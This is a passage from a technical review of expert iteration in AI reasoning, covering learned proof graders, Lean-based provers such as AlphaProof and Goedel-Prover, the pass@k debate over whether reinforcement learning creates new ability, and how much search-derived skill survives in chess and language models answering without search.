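The proof writer then trained with the grader's score as its main reward, plus a smaller reward for assessing its own proofs honestly. As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find, so the team needed new examples to train the grader. For each new proof, they ran many independent gradings and had the second model confirm any flaws. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with the experts' in spot checks.

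Repeated grading can catch errors that a single grading usually misses. If a grader has an independent 90% chance of missing a flaw each time, it will miss the flaw in all 64 gradings only 0.12% of the time. But if the grader can't detect that kind of flaw at all, 64 gradings are no better than one.

In its most intensive search, the system started with 64 proofs per problem and graded each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 gradings. If each grading is about as long as a proof, grading takes over 98% of the compute. Human experts marked the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem completely, it could usually identify the real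 flaws in its proof.

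## What has the method achieved in machine-checked mathematics?

A proof assistant such as Lean checks proofs mechanically, without a learned grader. The user states a theorem in a formal language and applies tactics, small programs that change the list of known facts and remaining goals. To prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", for example, one tactic assumes P and Q, and another splits the conclusion into two goals, which both follow immediately from the assumption. The tactics build a complete record of the argument, and a part of Lean called the kernel checks every step.

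This makes $f$ zero in the earlier formula for the share of accepted answers that are correct. A model that succeeds once in ten thousand attempts still produces clean training data, if the developer can run enough attempts.

The guarantee holds only if the kernel checks the whole proof. Lean lets people leave gaps in unfinished work with a placeholder, "sorry", and add their own axioms. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) found that a widely used interface to Lean had accepted invalid proofs, so they export every proof as standalone code and check it again. *ProofEvolve* (2026) likewise counts a proof only if it has no placeholders and passes a separate check of its axioms.

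Lean also can't check whether a formal statement matches the intended problem. If a translator turns an exercise into a statement about a number that is both above 2 and below 1, any conclusion follows because no such number exists, and Lean will correctly accept the proof. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, had to correct contradictory and false statements in miniF2F, a standard test of 488 competition problems.

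Finding a proof is harder than choosing a move in Go because a tactic can contain any formula, so the options are infinite. A prover also has no opponent that improves along with it, and the rules of Lean don't supply an easier theorem to practise on when one is too hard.

### Search alone against search with training

Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, ran the most direct early test of whether expert iteration beats search alone. Their language model, with 774 million parameters, proposed tactics and estimated how long the rest of the proof would be. The search took the most promising proof state, tried eight tactics on it in Lean and added the resulting states to its list, repeating these steps up to 512 times.

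In each round, Polu and colleagues' program searched once for a proof of each of about 25,000 theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main library. They then fine-tuned the original model on the human proofs and all the proofs found so far. The model learned tactics only from finished proofs, but it also learned which states to avoid from the dead ends in successful searches. After eight rounds, a single search proved 62.6% of held-out Mathlib theorems, up from 56.3%.

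For comparison, the researchers ran the same number of searches on the held-out theorems without retraining, and counted how many theorems each approach had proved so far. Because the loop had used extra compute on training and on searching the training theorems, they fitted a curve to the search-only results and shifted it to estimate what further search would have achieved with the same compute. The loop's total still grew substantially faster. However, the equal-compute comparison relies on an estimate, and the loop's total combines proofs from several successive models, which may help because different models fail on different theorems.

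In their tests on the 244 miniF2F validation problems, the model from before the training loop solved 41.2% with 64 searches per problem. A model trained on a wider set of statements solved the same share with eight. Each search takes about 0.1 hours on an A100 graphics processor, so training saved 5.6 processor-hours per problem. The full training run took about 2,000 processor-days, so the time saved would match the training time after about 8,600 problems.

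The stronger evidence for the loop comes from problems that search alone can't solve. Polu and colleagues generated 5,600 inequalities by combining well-known ones to different depths. They supplied 100 proofs of easy examples and none of hard ones. At the greatest depth, repeated search without training solved none of the 800 problems, while the loop solved six. Six is a small number, but it shows that the loop can progress from easier problems to ones that search alone didn't solve.

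The team also wrote 327 textbook exercises in Lean by hand, because Mathlib contains few competition-style problems. The loop solved 100 of them. All this training raised the score on the miniF2F test set from 33.6% to 36.6% with 64 searches, a modest gain on unfamiliar problems. The models could rarely chain more than two or three difficult steps.

Polu and colleagues also briefly tried other model sizes, though they didn't publish the measurements. Larger models solved more problems per search, but smaller ones often did better for the same total compute.

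### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, applied AlphaZero's loop to Lean on a much larger scale. Its 3-billion-parameter network, like AlphaZero's, proposes moves and estimates a position's value. Here the moves are tactics, and the value is the number of tactics still needed to finish the proof. When a tactic splits a goal into several, the search has to prove them all, so it favours the one that looks hardest and values the position by its longest branch.

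To get enough problems, Hubert and colleagues used a version of Gemini to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, many for each problem. They trained the translator much as STaR trains a solver. It wrote many translations of problems that experts had already formalised, and they kept those that AlphaProof could prove equivalent to the expert version. The translator's first attempt was right for 60% of 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

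Many training statements were therefore mistranslated, but this did less harm than the false positives in ordinary mathematics. A mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove, and Lean checked the result either way. A bad translation may make the practice less relevant, but it doesn't add a false proof to the training data.

A scheduling program chose which problems AlphaProof attempted. It gave priority to new problems and those AlphaProof solved only sometimes, lowered the priority of those AlphaProof always or never solved, and gave more search to problems with recent failures. This created something like the graded difficulty that self-play provides in Go. AlphaProof did not train on failed attempts. Nine-tenths of each training batch came from the proofs and disproofs it had found, and the rest from Mathlib.

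This main phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, where a TPU-day is one day's use of one of Google's AI chips. Translating the training problems took more, about 100,000 TPU-days. Training also made search much more efficient. The final network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulations per problem, a rate that earlier versions couldn't reach even with far more search.

AlphaProof could also train while working on the hardest problems. Gemini and programmed rules generated hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. A copy of AlphaProof then ran the same training loop on the variants and the target together. The table shows the share of problems solved on the miniF2F test set, on 258 past Olympiad problems without geometry, and on 189 problems from the Putnam competition.

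| Compute per problem | miniF2F | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours, search | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, training on variants | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, training on variants | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Hubert and colleagues credit training on variants with solving problems that more search couldn't. But this training used at least a hundred times as much compute as the longest search in the table. On the two harder sets, search gained 4 to 4.5 points for each tenfold increase in compute. If that had continued, search would have reached about 52% on the Olympiad problems and 48% on the Putnam problems with 50 TPU-days, and 56% and 53% with 500. The scores from training on variants are within about three points of these projections, three above and one below. Gains from search often flatten, so the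 projections may be too high, but these results don't settle which method is better at equal compute.

At the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four of the five required an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini suggested 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof then disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest, problem 6. After two to three days of training on variants for each problem, it proved three of the five, including problem 6, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together the two programs scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

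Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics. On past Olympiad problems, AlphaProof's best scores were 75.7% in number theory, 72.6% in algebra and 20.3% in combinatorics. The translator was also weakest in combinatorics, with a success rate of 33.3%, so a shortage of accurately translated practice problems may partly explain AlphaProof's low score there.

### What the open provers kept

Kripner and Straka built a system of this kind, NanoProof, with public data and less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's compute. It searches for proofs, trains on those it finds and repeats. It solved 50.8% of the miniF2F test set with 16 attempts per problem. Before training on a proof, NanoProof tries to remove unnecessary steps so that the next model learns from a cleaner trace. In a typical run, it removed steps from 59% of the proofs longer than one tactic.

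Most other open provers start from a large pretrained language model and write a whole proof before Lean checks it. *Goedel-Prover* (2025) used a nearly standard form of expert iteration. In the first round, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, an earlier open model, wrote 16 candidate proofs for each of 1.78 million statements. The team kept one valid proof per solved statement, trained a new prover on these proofs, and used it to write the next round's proofs. Each round took 384 processor-hours to write the proofs and 48 for one pass of training.

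*Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) kept expert iteration as an early stage and added reinforcement learning, in which the model also learned to repair proofs using Lean's error messages. Its proofs became less varied late in training, so the team averaged the new model's parameters with those of the starting model. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also relied on reinforcement learning. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) fine-tuned on synthetic examples of how to use Lean, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a valid proof and −1 otherwise. Its training set excluded problems the model had already proved more than three times.

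Expert iteration can still improve models that have already been trained with these methods. *FormalML* (2025) ran a single round on DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, with eight attempts at each of 88,174 problems. It reported a gain of about 20% in pass@1 on a test of filling in missing proof steps.

Some recent systems use models with no special training. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) combines general-purpose models into agents that plan a proof, check the plan, write the Lean code, and revise the plan when an attempt fails. It proved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition and 10 of 23 theorems at the level of a doctoral qualifying exam. General-purpose models are now good enough at mathematics and Lean that a developer can get strong results by organising the search well.

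### Small provers against large ones

The next table gives scores on the miniF2F test set, mostly from *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026). The figure for the 8-billion-parameter Goedel model comes from *Gödel's Poetry* (2025).

| Prover | Parameters | 32 attempts | Most attempts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 671 billion | 82.4% | 88.9% (8,192) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 32 billion | 88.1% | 92.2% (8,192) |
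| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 8 billion | 84.6% | – |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 4 billion | 86.1% | 89.8% (2,048) |

The smallest model beat the largest with the same number of attempts, so extra search can't explain its lead, which probably comes from better training data and methods. The models also differ less in compute per token than in parameter count, because the DeepSeek model uses only a small part of its network for each token.

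More search made up for smaller size when Pythagoras-Prover was compared with Goedel. The 4-billion-parameter Pythagoras-Prover scored higher with 2,048 attempts than the 32-billion-parameter Goedel model did with 32. The smaller model made 64 times as many attempts at about an eighth of the compute each, or about eight times the total compute if the attempts were equally long. When the larger model also made thousands of attempts, it regained the lead.

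A prover's results also depend on how it divides its budget between fresh attempts and repairs. *OProver* (2026) compared independent attempts with repeated repairs at the same total budget. On easier problems, sixteen rounds of repair worked best once the budget allowed that many. On PutnamBench, a set of 672 Putnam problems where few attempts succeeded, replacing fresh attempts with more repairs lowered the score. Snell and colleagues had found a similar pattern in ordinary mathematics. In *Compile to Compress*, Li, Tian and Wang (2026) trained provers to fix errors locally without keeping a long history of failed attempts. At comparable budgets, their provers achieved the best published PutnamBench results for models of about 8 and 32 billion parameters.

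None of this work compares systems with pretraining, proof training and search compute all held equal. Kripner and Straka estimate that pretraining the base model behind several open provers took around $10^{24}$ operations, which the provers' reported compute figures don't include. They consider it an open question whether small models with classical search can compete with large language models at equal compute.

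Provers now solve nearly all the problems in both benchmarks. Seed-Prover solved 99.6% of miniF2F. Its successor, Seed-Prover 1.5, solved 87.9% of PutnamBench in December 2025. By September 2026, several systems, including Aleph Prover and Midas Prover, had reported solving all 672 PutnamBench problems, according to *Numina Fuse* (2026).

### Ten thousand agents

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published the result of a far larger search. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time under a smooth outside force.

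An unreleased model ran the agents, which worked in groups and exchanged messages. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on this problem produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 13 million per agent, and cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Credit is in dispute because the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on related problems with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI denies having seen their work, but Willison's post of the same name (2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying the company didn't answer when asked whether it had trained the model on their sessions.

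This search relied less on Lean than AlphaProof's, where Lean checks every tactic. The agents found their proof first, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it. During the search, OpenAI passed useful results from one group of agents to others. Nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI included that solution in later prompts, so one search could build on another without retraining.

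The result shows what a very strong model can do with a very large search, but not how far search can make up for a weaker model. OpenAI attempted the problem partly because the new model was much better than earlier ones, and it published no comparison with a smaller model given as many agents.

The model was still in training, and OpenAI switched the agents to a newer version during the search. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether it trains on the agents' traces. The run is therefore an example of the search half of expert iteration, while AlphaProof and the Goedel provers are known to have also been trained on proofs they found.

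## Does training on found solutions create new ability?

A search can collect a solution only if at least one attempt reaches it. Sceptics therefore argue that training on these solutions makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but doesn't enable it to solve new ones. If they are right, expert iteration will run out of new problems to train on, because each round gets its data from problems that the current model solves at least once within the search budget. When that budget is $k$ attempts, pass@k measures the share of such problems.

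### Better with one attempt, worse with 256

Suppose training changes a model's success rates on four invented problems as follows:

| Problem | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 256 attempts, before | 256 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 95% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| B | 20% | 80% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| C | 2% | 0.1% | 99.4% | 22.6% |
| D | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
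| Average | 18.0% | 43.8% | 74.9% | 55.7% |

The trained model does far better with one attempt, but the untrained model does better with nine or more. Problem D stays at zero because no attempt produces a correct trace for the model to learn from.

Filtering alone doesn't explain the drop on problem C, since a network that imitated its accepted traces perfectly would always solve any problem it had sometimes solved before. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), Zhou (2026) attributes the loss to small samples. If training samples problem C in groups of eight attempts, 85% of the groups contain no correct answer and so give no direct signal. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the parameters that all problems share and makes the model's output less varied. The rare correct approach may disappear before training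 has reinforced it often enough.

### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this crossing in real models. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, they compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on six sets of problems ranging from grade-school exercises to AIME 2024. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

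Programming benchmarks showed the same trend, and lucky guesses are unlikely to explain it because they hardly ever pass a full set of software tests. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. It assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although that check covered only two problems. Training with 32 attempts per problem instead of eight raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

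One model, trained on traces written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, did stay ahead of its base model throughout. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation from a stronger teacher can add new reasoning patterns, while the reinforcement learning they tested did not.

### What sharpening assumes

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, developed a theory for a model that trains on its own answers without any outside check. In what they call sharpening, the model scores its answers, in the simplest version by the probability it gives to the whole text, and training shifts probability towards the answer with the highest score. Sharpening can't create information that the model doesn't have. But finding the most probable text can be extremely hard, even though computing the probability of a given text is easy, and training can improve the answers by doing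 that search in advance.

The theory requires the starting model to produce its best answer reasonably often. Let $y^*(x)$ be the model's most probable answer to question $x$. The coverage coefficient is

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right].$$

If this answer has a probability of 1% on half the questions and 0.01% on the other half, the coefficient is 5,050, and almost all of it comes from the second half. Huang and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any method that only samples from the starting model and reads off probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to this coefficient. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this limit, but only under further assumptions about the model.

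Sharpening also helps only if the answers to which the model assigns high probability tend to be good. In tests with seven models on six tasks, picking the most probable of 50 answers often beat the standard method of choosing the most likely token at each step. When the most probable answer is wrong, sharpening makes the model more consistently wrong. Using an answer key removes this second requirement, since it can identify a correct answer even if the model gives it a low probability. The first requirement remains because the model still has to produce that answer.

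### Lucky guesses and sound solutions

At a very large $k$ the comparison means little in practice, because a search with a thousand attempts would miss a solution that the model produces once in a million attempts 99.9% of the time. Yue and colleagues agree in general, but reply that their base models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is practical for developers to run.

Even those numbers leave room for luck. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, describe a set of probability exercises with only 30 different answers. Someone who picked one of the 30 at random would be right at least once in 128 tries 98.7% of the time. They propose a different measure, Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction $\tau$ of the attempts are correct. If $G(\tau)$ is that share, then

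$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

As $k$ grows, this average puts more weight on thresholds near zero. At $k = 256$ the mean threshold is about 0.4%, so pass@256 depends almost entirely on whether the model has at least a small chance of solving each problem.

On five mathematics tasks that differed from the training problems, the base model solved 14.9% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, compared with 22.7% for a model trained with GRPO. At a threshold of four-fifths, the figures were 1.1% and 12.0%. This gain matters to users who need dependable answers, but a developer collecting traces can also use rare successes if the solutions are sound.

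Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted correct answers only when the reasoning was also sound. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, they compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using a smaller language model to check each solution several times. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 all the way to 1,024 attempts. They argue that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, so rewarding correct answers also favours sound reasoning on average.

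However, the advantage was much less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model needed only a few attempts to find sound solutions. Training brought no improvement on Minerva. Yue and colleagues had also checked some of the reasoning by hand. Of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that their base model solved, 24 had at least one sound solution, as did five of six hard AIME problems. Luck clearly inflates pass@k on some tests, but it probably doesn't fully explain the crossing.

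### Combining steps the model already knows

Raising a model's success rate on single steps can greatly raise its success rate on long problems. If a solution takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it completes the solution in 0.24% of attempts. At 70% per step, it succeeds 16.8% of the time. Over ten steps, the same improvement takes the model from one success in about 170,000 attempts to one in 35. Training can therefore make an impractical search practical, even if it only makes familiar steps more probable.

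The five-step example comes from *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026). They invented four algebraic systems, including one based on the rotors of an Enigma machine, so that the models couldn't have already seen the exercises. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations only, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. After training, the models could solve 22.6% of the problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, with an average success rate of about 60%.

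That is a large practical gain, but 128 failed attempts don't prove that a model couldn't solve a problem. A model with a 0.24% success rate has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, and a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. Some Llama and Gemma models also got worse at operations they had already mastered.

Other experiments show that models don't always combine what they know. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found that reinforcement learning taught a model to chain text-changing functions it already knew, and the skill carried over to chains longer than those in training. Next-token training on the same data produced neither result. But in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025), a model that had seen only single operations in pretraining scored 0% on two-step combinations, and reinforcement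 learning didn't help. When pretraining included a few combined examples, reinforcement learning could build on them. The models in the algebra experiment had read a lot of multi-step text beforehand, which may explain why they did better.

The kind of combination also matters. *OMEGA* (2025) reports strong gains on separate mathematical skills but limited success on problems that needed two at once. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model that wrote programs to simulate moving objects went from nearly zero to 60–70% on new combinations of features, but stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion. Joining two pieces of code is probably easier than finding the idea that connects two areas of mathematics.

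### A test with known pretraining data

Nobody outside the developers knows exactly what data Qwen or Llama was pretrained on, so it is hard to tell whether a solution is new to them. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by pretraining their own model on chains of rules for rewriting symbols. They could check every step, so they caught right answers reached through invalid steps. The model trained further with reinforcement learning solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even when the pretrained model had far more attempts.

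Filtered fine-tuning, the simpler method that STaR and ReST-EM use, improved quickly and then levelled off. It produced many invalid shortcuts, while reinforcement learning concentrated on valid sequences that the model could reuse. The result also required pretraining to arrange the basic rules into procedures that later training could shorten. This is the best-controlled evidence that training can take a model beyond what it could practically do at the start, but it comes from an artificial language.

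A newer paper, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), concludes that reinforcement learning changes which answers a model gives but not how it represents its arithmetic errors internally. This supports the sceptics' view of the mechanism. The trained model could still solve new problems, since the ten-step calculation requires only a change in its output.

### How many rounds help

Most of ReST-EM's gain in mathematics came in its first round, and its second round made the model worse at coding. Yuan, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for longer in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, making 20 passes (epochs) through the MATH training problems with eight new attempts at each problem per pass. After epoch 5, the model's success rate on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, but its score on MATH-500 stayed around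 72%. By the end, it was solving 64% of the training problems in at least seven of eight attempts, so most of the training by then went to problems it had nearly mastered.

The next table shows their results on Minerva with a method that gives more weight to failed attempts.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| 5 epochs | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| 10 epochs | 37.6% | 78.3% |
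| 20 epochs | 38.9% | 77.9% |

The first five epochs gave four-fifths of the gain in pass@1, and pass@256 kept falling. The later epochs may do more harm than good for a developer who wants to search again with the trained model.

Yuan and colleagues also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable, mostly early in training, but more problems stopped being solvable. The average can therefore fall even when the model learns to solve new problems. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. These problems supplied no correct traces, so the model learned only which wrong answers to avoid, and the improvement can't have come from imitating found solutions.

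A method based on this finding raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3% (from 16 to 19 of the 30 problems), while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 46.7% (14 problems). Zhou also reports better pass@256 than ordinary GRPO, but with nearly the opposite method, which trains on problems that the base model solves at least once in eight attempts and keeps the model close to its original behaviour on the rest. Since both methods work, the exact cause of the drop is still uncertain.

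Harder problems can give the model something new to learn. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. Training on two-part problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part ones from 40.3% to 69.4%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58.5% to 78.4%. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), training on single functions raised accuracy on unseen four-function chains by 10 points, while the same amount of training on three-function chains raised it by 37.8 points.

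In *ProRL* (2025), the best-known case for longer training, Liu, Diao and colleagues argue that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. They suspected that earlier experiments had kept to one subject, such as mathematics, and stopped before the model had begun to explore. If so, Yue and colleagues measured the effect of short training on narrow data rather than a limit of the method. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team found new patterns of reasoning after training but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k. Longer training therefore seems able to add some solutions while losing others.

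### What an outside check or search adds

A model that filters its answers by its own judgement uses only information already in its parameters. A checker adds information each time it marks an answer right or wrong. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, learning which attempt is right narrows the possibilities about a thousandfold, or roughly ten bits. Training can then reinforce an answer that the model would have ranked far below a common mistake.

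But a checker can only sort the attempts it receives. A search that checks steps along the way can build solutions that the model would almost never write in one go. In the example with five steps and a 30% chance of getting each one right, sampling complete solutions takes about 412 attempts on average. If a perfect checker confirmed each step before the search moved on, the search would need about 17 single-step attempts on average. Lean can confirm that a tactic is valid but not that it leads to a proof, so the real reduction is smaller.

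Traces can also come from outside the model, such as from the game-playing experts in *Self-Play Search Distillation* or a stronger language model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) first uses repeated sampling to find problems at the edge of a model's ability. A teacher then gives guidance on these and harder problems, and reinforcement learning makes the new approaches reliable. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models.

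AlphaGo Zero's first network had random parameters, so training on outside feedback must have created its later skill. In Lean, where a lucky guess can't pass as a proof, Polu and colleagues' prover and AlphaProof both learned to solve problems that their earlier networks had failed to solve even with more search.

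## How much of the gain remains when the model answers without searching?

After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero still searched before each move. To measure the network's strength without search, Silver and colleagues entered it in a tournament where it played the move it gave the highest probability. The network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move. Taken literally, that 2,130-point gap means the network alone would beat the searching player about once in 200,000 games.

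But 3,055 is close to the 3,144 rating of AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 and ran its search on 176 graphics processors. A single pass through the trained network was therefore nearly as strong as an entire search program from two years earlier. Similarly, the Hex networks became stronger than the searches from early in training, but not stronger than the search they were currently guiding. A better network also improves the search, so the gap between the two can stay large even when the network retains much of the gain from search.

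### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) compared two chess programs, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, with and without search. Leela Chess Zero is open-source and builds on AlphaZero. The table gives their tournament Elo ratings.

| Program | Network picks a move | Network rates each resulting position | 400 simulations per move |
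|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The program still does some search, because it looks one move ahead to rate each resulting position. Even so, a full search adds another 440 to 480 points, enough to score about 93% against the program without full search.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to imitate the chess engine Stockfish 16. They had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in the positions from 10 million human games, which gave 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. This would have taken about 24 years on a single processor. The network, which has 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates. It plays by scoring every legal move and choosing the one with the highest score.

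In the same tournament, the network had a rating of 2,299 against other programs, compared with 2,711 for Stockfish at the speed used to produce the training data. The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and Stockfish solved 99.8%. Memorisation can't explain the network's score, because only 1.3% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. In fast online games against people, the network's rating was 2,895, which is grandmaster level. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that its rating was lower against programs because people tend to resign lost positions that programs play on, programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely, and the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

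Some of the network's failures occur because it has no plan and no memory of the game. Its input is only the current position, so it can't detect when repeating a position will lead to a draw. In an overwhelmingly winning position, several moves may get the top score, and the network can keep switching between ways of winning until it loses the advantage. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions, so search contributes slightly to the network's results.

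Larger networks played better. The rating rose from 2,025 with 9 million parameters to 2,259 with 136 million and 2,299 with 270 million, or roughly 40 to 56 points per doubling. If that continued, matching Stockfish would take a network 170 to 1,200 times larger than the largest of these. This is close to the range Gwern claimed for a short search, but it extrapolates a long way from three sizes. Ruoss and colleagues are unsure whether size alone would close the gap.

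Playing without search didn't save computation either. If the network processes the board again for each of about 30 legal moves, choosing one takes roughly $10^{12}$ operations. AlphaZero uses about as many for 400 simulations because its network is much smaller. Training the transformer took about $5 \times 10^{21}$ operations by the $6ND$ formula, while producing the Stockfish data probably took less than 2% of that. Search usually takes most of the compute when a language model writes its own traces, but here the search was fast compared with the transformer. Training also had to cover many positions at once, as Jones pointed out for Hex.

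Newer networks play better without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4, a later Leela network trained on self-play with search, plays at grandmaster level when it picks moves in a single pass. It also won all five games against a human rated above 2100, though that is a much easier test.

### Answers with no written reasoning

A language model can search inside its chain of thought, so it may still be searching after the external search is removed. It relies entirely on its weights only when it answers without writing out any reasoning.

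In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to train Llama-2-70B-chat to answer without writing out steps. They had the model work through each question several times using written steps and kept the answer if it was consistent enough, without checking it against an answer key. They then fine-tuned the same model on the questions and answers alone.

| Task | Direct answer, before | With written steps | Direct answer, after training |
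|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Judging which of two responses is better | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| GSM8K word problems | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

On the judging task, which is scored by agreement with human judges, the trained model agreed with them more often than the slow method did, and it gave its verdict in 4 tokens instead of about 2,100. On the last-letters task, much of the gain came from practice, because training on the model's own direct answers, filtered in the same way, already raised the score to 69.5%.

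On GSM8K, the trained model kept none of the gain when it answered without searching. Only 57% of the training answers were correct, which probably hurt, but a more basic problem is that a word problem takes several steps that depend on one another. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces a token. Writing down an intermediate result lets it start the next step with a fresh pass through all the layers.

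Later models can do much more without writing out their reasoning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) cites work on single passes by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 mostly easy competition problems. It solved 45% when it had to answer immediately and 90.6% when it could first write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Inserting meaningless text before the answer, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, raised the 45% to 51%, and so did repeating the problem. The extra tokens let the model do more calculations in parallel, though they don't add layers.

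The 45% can't all be credited to training on reasoning traces. According to Epoch AI, single-pass ability seems to be growing exponentially, but reinforcement learning doesn't appear to be driving the growth, which may depend on larger models. If so, a developer who wants good answers without written reasoning still needs a large model.

### A small model with a large model's chains

The best-known distilled reasoning models imitate the long reasoning chains of a larger model instead of answering directly. *DeepSeek-R1* compares this distillation with more than 10,000 steps of direct reinforcement learning, both starting from the 32-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5-32B.

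| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, vote of 64 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 60.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Imitating R1 | 72.6% | 83.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). The student came within about seven points of this teacher, which has 21 times as many parameters. The saving in compute per token is much smaller than 21-fold, because R1 uses only a small part of its network for each token.

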